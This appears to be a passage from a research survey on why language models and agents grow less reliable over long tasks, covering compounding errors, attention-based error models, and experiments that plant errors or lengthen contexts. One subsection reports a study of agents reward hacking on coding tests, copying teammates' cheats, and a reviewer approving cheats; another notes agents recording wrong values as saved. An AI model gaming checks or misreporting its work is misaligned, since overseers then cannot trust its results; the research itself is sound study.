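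Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when no candidate model matches the target exactly. They measure error as the squared distance between the model's and the target's probability distributions over whole sequences. For sequences of length T, next-token prediction can select a model whose squared distance from the target is of order T times that of the best candidate. They prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those used in DAgger-style training, can avoid growth of this order. A statistical method can avoid it but is computationally impractical. A constant discrepancy at every token would also make the squared distance grow in proportion to T at first, so these results give a reason for long outputs to be less accurate, but not for later tokens to be worse than earlier ones.

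Reinforcement learning trains a model on histories it generates itself. The model produces whole attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Since the attempts contain the model's own mistakes, it can learn to notice and repair them. The uTe bound applies to any learner with error rate e in the situations its own actions lead to, however it was trained, so this training could in principle make total loss grow linearly rather than quadratically with run length. But the training does not guarantee that e is small, and it cannot make an irreversible action reversible. A single reward at the end also gives little information about which step went wrong. The training covers only runs of the length it used, so a run ten times longer may again produce unfamiliar histories.

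### An error rate that rises with every step

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the first-error hazard itself rises. They study tasks in which a model must keep track of an exact state through a series of operations. In the main task, the model rearranges a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping adjacent items, and writes out the list after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60.

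They assume that after a correct history, the error rate at step d is

e₀ + gd

Multiplying the chances of success over m steps gives a probability of an error-free run of at most

exp(−me₀ − gm(m+1)/2)

The term in m² makes this fall faster than any exponential. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they estimate e₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001. The table compares these values with a constant error rate of 2%.

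| Steps | Error rate at that step | Error-free runs, rising rate | Error-free runs, constant 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3% | 77% | 82% |
| 20 | 4% | 54% | 67% |
| 30 | 5% | 34% | 55% |
| 60 | 8% | 4% | 30% |

If the line continued far beyond the measured range, it would cross the 1/6 threshold of von Neumann's majority gate near step 147.

GPT-4o's measured accuracy was 78% at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. The formula's close match to these figures is weak evidence for it, because Guo and colleagues fitted its parameters to the same accuracy curve. They acknowledge that they did not measure error rates after a correct history, which the formula requires. Accuracy also differs from the chance of an error-free run, because a model that makes an error and recovers can still reach the target.

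The "deterministic horizon", the depth at which accuracy falls to 50%, was 22 for GPT-4o and between 19 and 31 for the twelve models tested, all from 2024 and 2025. Among the open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, it was 19 or 20 for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with 70 to 72 billion. Under the formula fitted to GPT-4o, accuracy falls to 95% after only 2.4 steps.

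A single constant error rate for all puzzles fits the accuracies much worse than a rising one. But deeper puzzles also tend to have longer lists, and a longer list could make every step harder. If GPT-4o erred at a constant rate of 2.5% per step in puzzles of depth 10 and 3.5% in puzzles of depth 30, its accuracies would again be 78% and 34%, without the error rate rising during any run.

Guo and colleagues cite two other tasks as controls: following inputs through a machine with a fixed number of states, and tracing signals through a circuit of fixed width. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at 21 steps on one and 23 on the other, close to its result on the list puzzles. List length is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But the 50% point does not determine the shape of the accuracy curve, because a constant error rate of about 3.2% per step would also give 50% accuracy at 21 steps.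 A more direct test would be to check whether the same early steps go wrong more often in longer tasks.

They did measure how errors follow one another. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. (A step presumably counts as correct if it follows from the state before it, since otherwise nearly every step after a mistake would be wrong.) If only the previous step matters, the long-run error rate s satisfies

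s = 0.031(1−s) + 0.089s

which gives s = 0.031/0.942, or about 3.3%. Errors are nearly three times as likely after an error, yet this raises the average by only 0.2 percentage points, because few steps follow an error. The rate also settles within two or three steps, so clustering of this kind cannot explain a rise that continues for dozens of steps.

In this two-state model, the history-conditional error rate never exceeds 8.9%. Part of the clustering may again reflect differences in difficulty, because the figures pool steps of different depths.

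Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises because attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows, leaving less for those that record the current state. In five open-weight models, they measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out. It grew by at least 0.023 bits per step, from a typical level of 4.2 bits. They calculate that this growth accounts for only about 11% of the fitted rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weakening attention on the tokens that record the state, which they did not measure separately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.68 and −0.74, but both change with depth, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other.

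They also cut the context window of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and its 50% point fell only from 28 steps to 27. They take this as evidence that window size is not the limit. The test is less informative than it looks, because the model's solutions averaged about 1,400 tokens and would usually have fitted in either window.

Attempts to improve the models' reasoning helped little on deep puzzles. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one percentage point, and revealing the minimum number of swaps added four to seven. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions added 6.2 points at depths up to 10 but only 0.2 beyond depth 40. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of an architectural limit, but exposure bias could also explain why the benefit faded, because the training solutions contained no mistakes and so gave the model no practice in recovering from them.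 Letting models call an exact solver raised accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 from 17–42% to 76–94%.

### Small attention errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also trace mistakes to attention but derive a different curve. They treat the real model as a slightly misadjusted copy of an imaginary transformer that always gets the task right. The misadjustment shifts the model's internal output. The model still picks the correct token as the nearest one until the shift exceeds a threshold, after which it picks a wrong token.

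Choosing the nearest token removes small errors, much as von Neumann's restoring stages do. But the same misadjusted parameters process every token in the context, so the errors they cause can add up instead of cancelling. In a long enough task, the total error crosses the threshold beyond which the nearest token is the wrong one.

Let c be the length of the task, such as the number of items in a list to reverse. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest shift during an answer has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to c. The answer is right if the sum of their squares stays below a limit. Their formula for accuracy is equivalent to

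a(c) = P(χ²_q < q/(rc²))

where χ²_q is the sum of q squared standard normal variables. The parameter r expresses the size of the elementary errors relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With q = 4, accuracy is about 60% when c = 1/√r.

They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on three thinking models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing lists, several kinds of arithmetic and Towers of Hanoi. Some prompts spelled out the algorithm, to rule out failures caused by not knowing the method. The formula fitted most of the results well.

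A constant error rate per output token did not fit the measured accuracy, because it cannot produce accuracy that stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls steeply, as it did here. The table compares the model at q = 4 and r = 0.00025, close to the fitted values for Flash on list reversal, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 60.

| Length c | Threshold formula | Constant error rate of 0.71% |
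| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 40 | 96% | 75% |
| 60 | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | 19% | 49% |
| 200 | 2% | 24% |

Raju and Netrapalli argue that the independence assumption also fails, because if the model encodes an early token incorrectly, the faulty encoding affects every later output.

The good fit does not show how the small errors accumulate. If they were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of c rather than with c, and that version fits the data equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the version with c because its values of q are easier to interpret. But on a task that applies a series of linear formulas to a number, q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro. The number of plausible wrong answers should not differ so much between models doing the same task, so q may partly reflect something else.

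The formula failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths, which would violate their assumption of one slightly misadjusted model. When they made Pro use a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy followed the formula's curve, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

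Another prompt instructed Flash to convert numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, to label each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary one. This is consistent with the errors coming from attention to the wrong digits, but the new prompt also changed the procedure and included an instruction to check the conversions carefully.

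Raju and Netrapalli's curve shows how accuracy varies across tasks of different lengths. Each data point records whether a whole answer was right, not where the first mistake occurred, so the curve does not show the error rate within one run. If it were read as survival within a single run, the first-error hazard would climb to about 3% near step 80 and fall to 1.9% by step 200. That reading assumes that the first 40 steps of a 200-step task are exactly as hard as a 40-step task. In list reversal, the whole list is in the context before the model writes its first item, so a longer list could make even that item harder.

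The input determines whether the shift crosses the threshold, so the error probability is an average over inputs rather than a chance of error at each step. Taken literally, this means rerunning a problem would reproduce the same mistake, so voting among copies of the language model would help little.

The two attention theories differ most for very long tasks. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the error rate keeps rising towards 1 and accuracy falls faster than any exponential. In Raju and Netrapalli's, accuracy eventually falls as c^(−q), which is slower than the decline under any constant error rate. With q = 4, for example, doubling an already very long task divides accuracy by about 16. The two formulas are hard to distinguish experimentally at such lengths because almost every answer is wrong.

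## Experiments that plant errors in a model's history

Recorded runs cannot show that one error causes the next, because task difficulty alone can make errors cluster. Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether the history-conditional error rate depends on past errors. The experimenter writes the model's history, keeping the task and the number of earlier turns the same and changing only whether the earlier answers are right. If the model then makes more mistakes after wrong answers than after right ones, the wrong answers caused the increase.

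Experimenters can also use this method to measure how strong that dependence is. In the simple feedback model described earlier, b is the slope of the error rate against the share of past answers that are wrong, so they can estimate it by setting that share to different values and measuring the error rate at each. In a made-up example, a model errs 5% of the time after a clean history and 25% of the time when half of its past answers are wrong. Then b is (0.25−0.05)/0.5 = 0.4, and without planted errors the model's error rate would settle at 0.05/(1−0.4), or about 8%.

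*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) reported a related effect within single answers. Models that began an answer with a false statement often went on to support it with further false claims, including ones they could identify as false when asked separately. In a long run, the wrong text is in the record of earlier steps rather than in the same answer.

### Running totals with wrong answers in the history

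Sinha and colleagues chose a task with very easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary in which each of 100 five-letter words stands for a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the plan, so the model can fail only in carrying out the plan. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

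All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce that many failed runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty seems to lie in doing both while carrying a total forward.

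To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1. Since that history contained no errors, this drop is an effect of length. Increasing the share of wrong replies lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, although the number of turns stayed the same, and this additional drop is called self-conditioning.

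Writing correct answers into the history also lets the experimenter use every run to estimate something close to the first-error hazard at turn 100. Few natural runs would reach that turn without an error.

Larger models were more accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But the accuracy of these three still fell as the planted errors increased. Greater size therefore largely removes the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models do both well and badly here because they predict the likeliest continuation of the context. After a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. This explanation differs a little from exposure bias,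 in which models make errors because the history is unfamiliar.

Self-conditioning also differs from inheriting a wrong value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) added 10 to a counter in Qwen3-8B's history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false value 16 to 20 steps later. Those later steps would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' definition of step accuracy.

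### Why thinking might help

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, so b was close to zero on this task.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may benefit because the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the answers, so each turn's reasoning started afresh. The models' reasoning did not discuss their earlier answers. They presumably still used the latest total to work out the next one, but they needed nothing else from their past output, whereas an agent repairing software usually needs much more.

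The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In another test, the researchers prompted Gemma3 to reason step by step and filled its history with program-written reasoning, some of it wrong. Its accuracy still fell as the planted errors increased, which shows only that writing out reasoning is not enough to prevent the decline. But Gemma3 was not a thinking model and it also saw the old reasoning, so it differed from Qwen3 in both suspected causes. The researchers could not delete the old reasoning, because Gemma3 then copied the bare answers in its history and stopped reasoning.

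If deleting old reasoning is what protects the model, agents that keep it in context may lose the protection. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which did not plant errors, found that Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was deleted and about 3,600 when it was kept. Other kinds of extra context can have a similar effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models with more text in their context checked their own work less often, and that inserting a sentence telling them to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy.

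### Wrong answers in the context of thinking models

No one seems to have directly repeated the running-total experiment on the thinking models of late 2026. In the closest tests, the context contains wrong answers to the same question the model is asked, which is more like a failed first attempt than a long run.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. The table shows average accuracy on 60 problems from four mathematics competitions, chosen to be hard but solvable.

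| Model | No wrong draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, even though thinking models in its family ignored wrong totals. So thinking does not protect a model from every kind of error in its history. The two strongest models lost only two or three points, which is weak evidence of an effect in a test of 60 problems.

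Most models still did worse when told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. Among answers where the models had themselves judged the draft to be wrong, GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy, while two models from Nvidia's Nemotron family recovered. To investigate why, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers into an expression equal to 24. They represented each expression as a tree to measure how similar two solutions were. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it in structure than the ones they wrote without it.

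Models can also copy errors more literally, by repeating the planted answer itself. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question several times, with the same wrong reply already filled in each time. On spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. In three small open models, accuracy dropped by 10–42% after one planted mistake, depending on the subject, and by 24–62% after five. When Qwen3-4B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, its answer matched the planted one 87% of the time after two planted replies and 94% after ten. Repeating an earlier answer cannot explain the running-total result, because the right total changes every turn and an old one is no help.

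Nam and colleagues also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which bears on the first explanation of why thinking helped. With three planted mistakes in the context, Gemma-2-2B averaged 22% on three sets of reasoning questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 29%, and adding planted mistakes to the training raised it to 46%. Neither kind of training helped Qwen3-4B on those questions. On questions about social situations, ordinary training raised its average from 46% to 47%, while training with planted mistakes raised it to 65%. Rewarding right answers is therefore not enough alone, at least for small models, and whether the training histories contain errors may matter more. The trained models did not reliably get better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts.

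### Errors planted in the runs of agents

Agents act on an environment, which makes it harder to change the history alone. Sinha and colleagues instead looked for self-conditioning in agents by rereading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 48% of cases in ALFWorld, the simulated household; 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop; and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers with tools. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are subjective and cover only failed runs, and nobody tested whether the same agents would have done better with a clean history.

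In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran that test in ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. They stopped runs partway through and inserted one to three invalid actions with the resulting error messages, without changing the state of the household or the number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of equal length at the same points. The table shows the loss in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way and halfway through a run.

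| Turns inserted | Loss from failed actions | Loss from neutral turns | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7 and 4.3 | 0.9 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 and 6.0 | 3.8 and 3.0 | 1.9 and 3.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 and 8.8 | 5.6 and 5.9 | 2.6 and 2.9 |

Inserting failed actions reduced performance more than inserting neutral text in every case, so the content of the failures does harm. But the difference did not clearly grow with the number of failures, and with three inserted turns, about two-thirds of the loss came from the added length.

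In the same model's natural runs, errors were associated with a much larger drop in success, from 40% in runs without errors to 8% in runs with at least one. Most of that 32-point gap probably comes from something other than the text of the errors, such as harder tasks, although a natural run may contain many more than three failures. Deleting two existing failures raised success by 14 to 20 points, a much larger effect than inserting two. But deletion also shortened the context and was possible only in runs that already contained at least two failures.

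Some agents are hardly affected by a bad start. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B part of an earlier failed run, and replayed its actions so that the environment matched. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a program that predicts the properties of materials, success rates stayed close to normal. This is only a partial counterexample, because a run that failed late may have had no errors in its early steps.

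In the running-total task, the error is only in the text of the history, so correcting the text removes it. In a real task, a wrong action also leaves an error in the environment, such as a false database entry. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, edited the text and the environment separately. They froze runs of a planning task at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. With the history unedited, the continuing model got 50% of the next few values right. It got 44% right when the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value being saved but left the wrong one in the environment. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, it got 66% right.

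They found the same pattern in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications. After an agent tried to change a database, they varied whether the message it received reported success or failure, and whether the change had really happened:

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change did not happen | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| Change happened | 49% | 38% |

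Histories that looked clean made these agents perform worse, because removing the record of a mistake also removed information about what needed repair. Wiping errors from the context is therefore safe only once someone has repaired their effects. The result also suggests that self-conditioning was not the main danger for these agents, though it may still have been present, since each history in the planning task had only one selected error altered and most of the runs came from other models. An agent's record can also disagree with the actual state without any editing. Among 1,074 runs of the planning task that the agent had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully saved.

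### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

The wrong actions in a context can also be deliberate rule violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on programming tests. Each problem included one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing special code just to pass it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with tools and a medium level of reasoning.

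Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Thinking therefore does not make a model unaffected by bad actions in its context. In the condition closest to self-conditioning, Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents copied it. All 84 copied it when it appeared under a teammate's name.

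The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where the record of teammates' work was empty. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

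Copying a cheat can help an agent pass a check that honest work fails, whereas repeating an execution error, such as a wrong total, gains it nothing. A teammate's cheat supplies a working method, and the label suggests that the method is allowed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission can also increase cheating without an example to copy. Among agents shown no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this. These experiments show that context can greatly change how often agents take a bad action, but not that arithmetic errors would spread in the same way.

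They do expose a weakness in checking that applies to both. Catching a bad step is not enough if other agents can still read it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

A planted error may not look like one the model would make. Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Artificial errors could therefore understate the effect of natural ones. They could also overstate it, because a history in which half the entries are unrelated wrong totals is stranger than most models would produce, and a model might treat it as a sign that accuracy does not matter. Nam and colleagues reduced this problem in their mathematics and coding tests by planting each model's own most common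 wrong answer where it had one, and accuracy still dropped sharply. But randomly chosen wrong answers also did harm in their multiple-choice tests, so planted errors do not have to closely resemble the model's own to have an effect.

A model's own wrong answer can affect later turns of a conversation both by staying in the model's memory and by changing the user's next question. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects by planting a wrong answer only in the model's memory, only in the input that produces the user's next question, in both, or in neither. For agents with tools, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes changing a tool call after the model has written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The agent then receives a real result for the wrong city and can discover the error only from that result.

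Synthetic tasks are easy to score because each step has one right answer. Software repair and research often allow several good next actions, and the agent can still learn something useful from an action that fails. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. A value of b measured on running totals could therefore be too high for an agent that learns from error messages, or too low for one whose mistakes stay in the files it works on.

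## Experiments that lengthen the task or the context

As a run gets longer, the number of previous steps and the amount of text in the context both grow. The context often also contains more text that resembles the information the current step requires, such as outdated versions of the same total. These factors increase together in an ordinary run, but they have different consequences for reliability. If only the amount of text raises the error rate, an agent can hold the rate down by keeping its context short. That will not help if the number of steps raises the rate directly, and the rate could then cross any threshold in a long enough run.

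### More text around the same question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted unrelated essays between the facts and the question. The problems came from school mathematics, multiple-choice exams, programming, and an artificial task of adding 3 of 50 listed numbers. To check that the models could still find the facts, the researchers asked them to recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%.

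Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the damage but did not remove it, even when the facts came after all the spaces, next to the question. In the strictest test, the researchers blocked all attention to the filler, so the model processed the same words as in the short problem and only their positions in the input differed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the adding task and from 57% to 7% on programming. Mistral-7B lost between 8 and 34 percentage points, depending on the task. Du and colleagues connect this to training that exposes models to some positions more than others. If they are right, better training could reduce the effect.

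The filler contains no earlier steps and no mistakes, so length alone can raise the chance of an error even when the model has made no earlier mistakes. But the two models tested most thoroughly are small. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o's score did not fall on the adding task and fell 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0's score on school mathematics rose 6 points. A Claude model's score fell 68 points on the exam questions, but its results need checking because the paper gives identical figures for it on two unrelated tasks.

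Newer models also lose accuracy as the context grows. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports this for two large 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, in tests that mostly used 16,000 tokens or fewer. Both models made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context. In a long run, a fact that the agent read early moves towards the middle as text accumulates after it.

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models could find a stated fact almost perfectly but did much worse when they had to follow a long series of changes, such as cups being swapped, coins moving between piles, or orders arriving in a market. On those tasks they often did no better than a naive baseline. The researchers told the models not to use code to solve the tasks, though a working agent normally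 could. Longer inputs also contained more changes to follow, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps.

At a fixed context length, the error rate depends on the context's contents and the task. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of about 128,000 tokens and asked them to find a sequence of words in it that satisfied certain rules. Each list contained exactly one such sequence, so the right answer was the same whether the prompt asked for any matching sequence or all of them. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all of them, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. A single curve of error rate against context length would therefore describe only one model on one type of task.

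### More text or more work

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, had models apply one simple operation to every record in a file, such as sorting the record's few identifiers, and write out the results. As the file grew, the input and the required output became longer, but the operation stayed equally simple. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with thinking off, got 91% of records right when input and output totaled 4,000 tokens, and 55% when they totaled 128,000.

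Results varied widely around that average. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek still got 96% of the arithmetic records right but only 26% of the table entries. On the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could still sort but were no longer tracking their position. The scoring also magnifies some mistakes. If the records are not numbered and the model skips one, every later record counts as wrong.

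*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) varied the amount of text and the amount of work independently. The researchers gave sixteen models collections of items, such as film reviews, to classify and count, using only items that every model had handled correctly when given them alone. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens and barely changed the success rate. Adding items lowered the success rate far more, to below 20% for every model with 2,000 items.

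They conclude that the number of items matters more than the length of the context. Adding items can lower the success rate even if each item is no harder, because the model must report an exact total and one misjudged item is usually enough to make the answer wrong. A constant error rate of 0.08% per item would reduce the success rate to 20% at 2,000 items.

The same caution applies to *ProgramDistill* (2026), which tests agents on software repairs that depend on one another. As the depth of the repair task increased from 1 to 8, the success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Deeper tasks were still harder among runs with similar prompt lengths, so the extra text cannot be the whole explanation. A constant error rate could explain the whole fall, because if depth 8 means eight repairs, each as likely to succeed as a single one, the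 expected success rate is 0.834^8, or 23.4%. One matching point may be a coincidence, but the fall in success gives no reason to think that later repairs are harder.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring every task separately. The study took questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts and put several unrelated ones into the same prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question was about 7 percentage points lower than when it answered the question alone. Compounding cannot explain this, since one wrong answer does not make the others wrong. The models also did not run out of context, since most responses used less than a quarter of the window.

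The models spent less reasoning on each question when a prompt contained more of them. With k questions in a prompt, reasoning per question was roughly k^m times what the model used when given that question alone, with a median m of −0.54 across models and datasets. At that median, each of ten questions gets about 29% of its usual reasoning. Questions that normally needed long reasoning were affected most. When Li and colleagues deliberately cut the reasoning short, accuracy fell in the same pattern, which supports the idea that the lost reasoning causes the errors.

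The size of the effect depends on the model and on how the questions were selected. In a test without preselected questions, putting six in each prompt lowered Claude Opus 5's accuracy only from 89.5% to 88.7%, though some smaller models lost more than 10 points. Still, the finding raises the possibility that a model does worse on its first question because it has nine more to answer, which neither past mistakes nor accumulated text would explain.

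### One agent with several error rates

Serval's ledger experiment measured several error rates in the same run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its context. Serval scored each component separately in 20 runs and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

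The counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout the run. Duplicate recognition got worse. Among runs that had not yet made a duplicate-recognition error, the rate of such errors was 0.19% per step up to step 200 and 1.1% afterwards. By the end, 19 of the 20 runs had made at least one.

Late duplicates were also farther from the codes they repeated. The ledger repeated codes after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps, and the longer gaps were only possible later in the run. At distances of 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it did not get worse at recognising duplicates at those distances. But after step 200 it also had to recognise the more distant duplicates, and it missed 28 of 160. False alarms rose too, from 1 in 3,860 new codes before step 200 to 39 in 3,740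 after it. By then there were many more old codes to confuse with a new one, but the context was also longer and the model had completed more steps, and the experiment did not separate these possible causes.

Self-conditioning might explain some of the rise, because a run with no duplicate errors could still contain other mistakes. Serval therefore also measured the error rate using only steps where the whole history was correct. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. This rate is a true first-error hazard, but five errors are too few to measure the rise precisely.

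The counter also failed when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. It went wrong in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. The added text affected copying and adding much less, if at all. The total amount of text is an unlikely cause, because each block disappeared from the history after its message. The context at step 100 was only about 800 tokens longer than the usual 5,900.

A shorter block, which listed the codes seen so far, broke the counter sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. In a later test, a block in the same format with codes that never occurred in the ledger broke it about as quickly, so the relevance of the codes does not seem to explain the difference, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule this out. However, the list of seen codes also cut duplicate-recognition errors to about a quarter on one machine.

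When Serval planted a false count, the model kept counting from it, so it may simply have been adding one to the last number it had written. That could explain why the counter was so stable without these blocks. This method works as long as the last number is right, but it can't detect an error. A reminder of the true count before every message corrected the counter within two steps. Serval notes that errors did appear in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), where a model computed a checksum through 196 dependent tool calls, in a round number that the model was not writing down.

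A single error rate for this agent would average over components that behave differently, and it would change with the mix of work. Larger models also do not improve every component equally. After step 173, the duplicate-recognition error rate was 1.3% per step for Qwen3-8B and 0.05% for Qwen3-32B. But the counter went wrong in 2 of 20 runs with the larger model and in none with the smaller one. A fault-tolerance proof would need an upper bound on the error rate that holds for the most error-prone component in the conditions where it errs most.

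### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested directly whether a step becomes harder when it belongs to a longer task. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step k, the model multiplies the previous result by the kth entry of a and adds the kth entry of b:

x_k = a_k x_(k−1) + b_k

Every result is a whole number from 0 to 9. Each 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a matching 48-step task, with the same numbers and right answers. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B on 100 such pairs, eight times at each length, with thinking on.

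In the first experiment, the model got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. The shorter version did better for 65 of the 100 pairs and worse for 17. Three further experiments with new numbers, one of them on a different model, also found a drop in accuracy.

The gap was largest near the end of the shorter task. In the second experiment, with the model developers' recommended settings, Zhao looked at runs that were correct through step 18. Of these, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Averaged over the six steps, the error rate was about 0.3% per step in the short task and 2.4% in the long one. The exact ratio is uncertain because in another sample the short-task figure was 5.4% rather than 1.8%.

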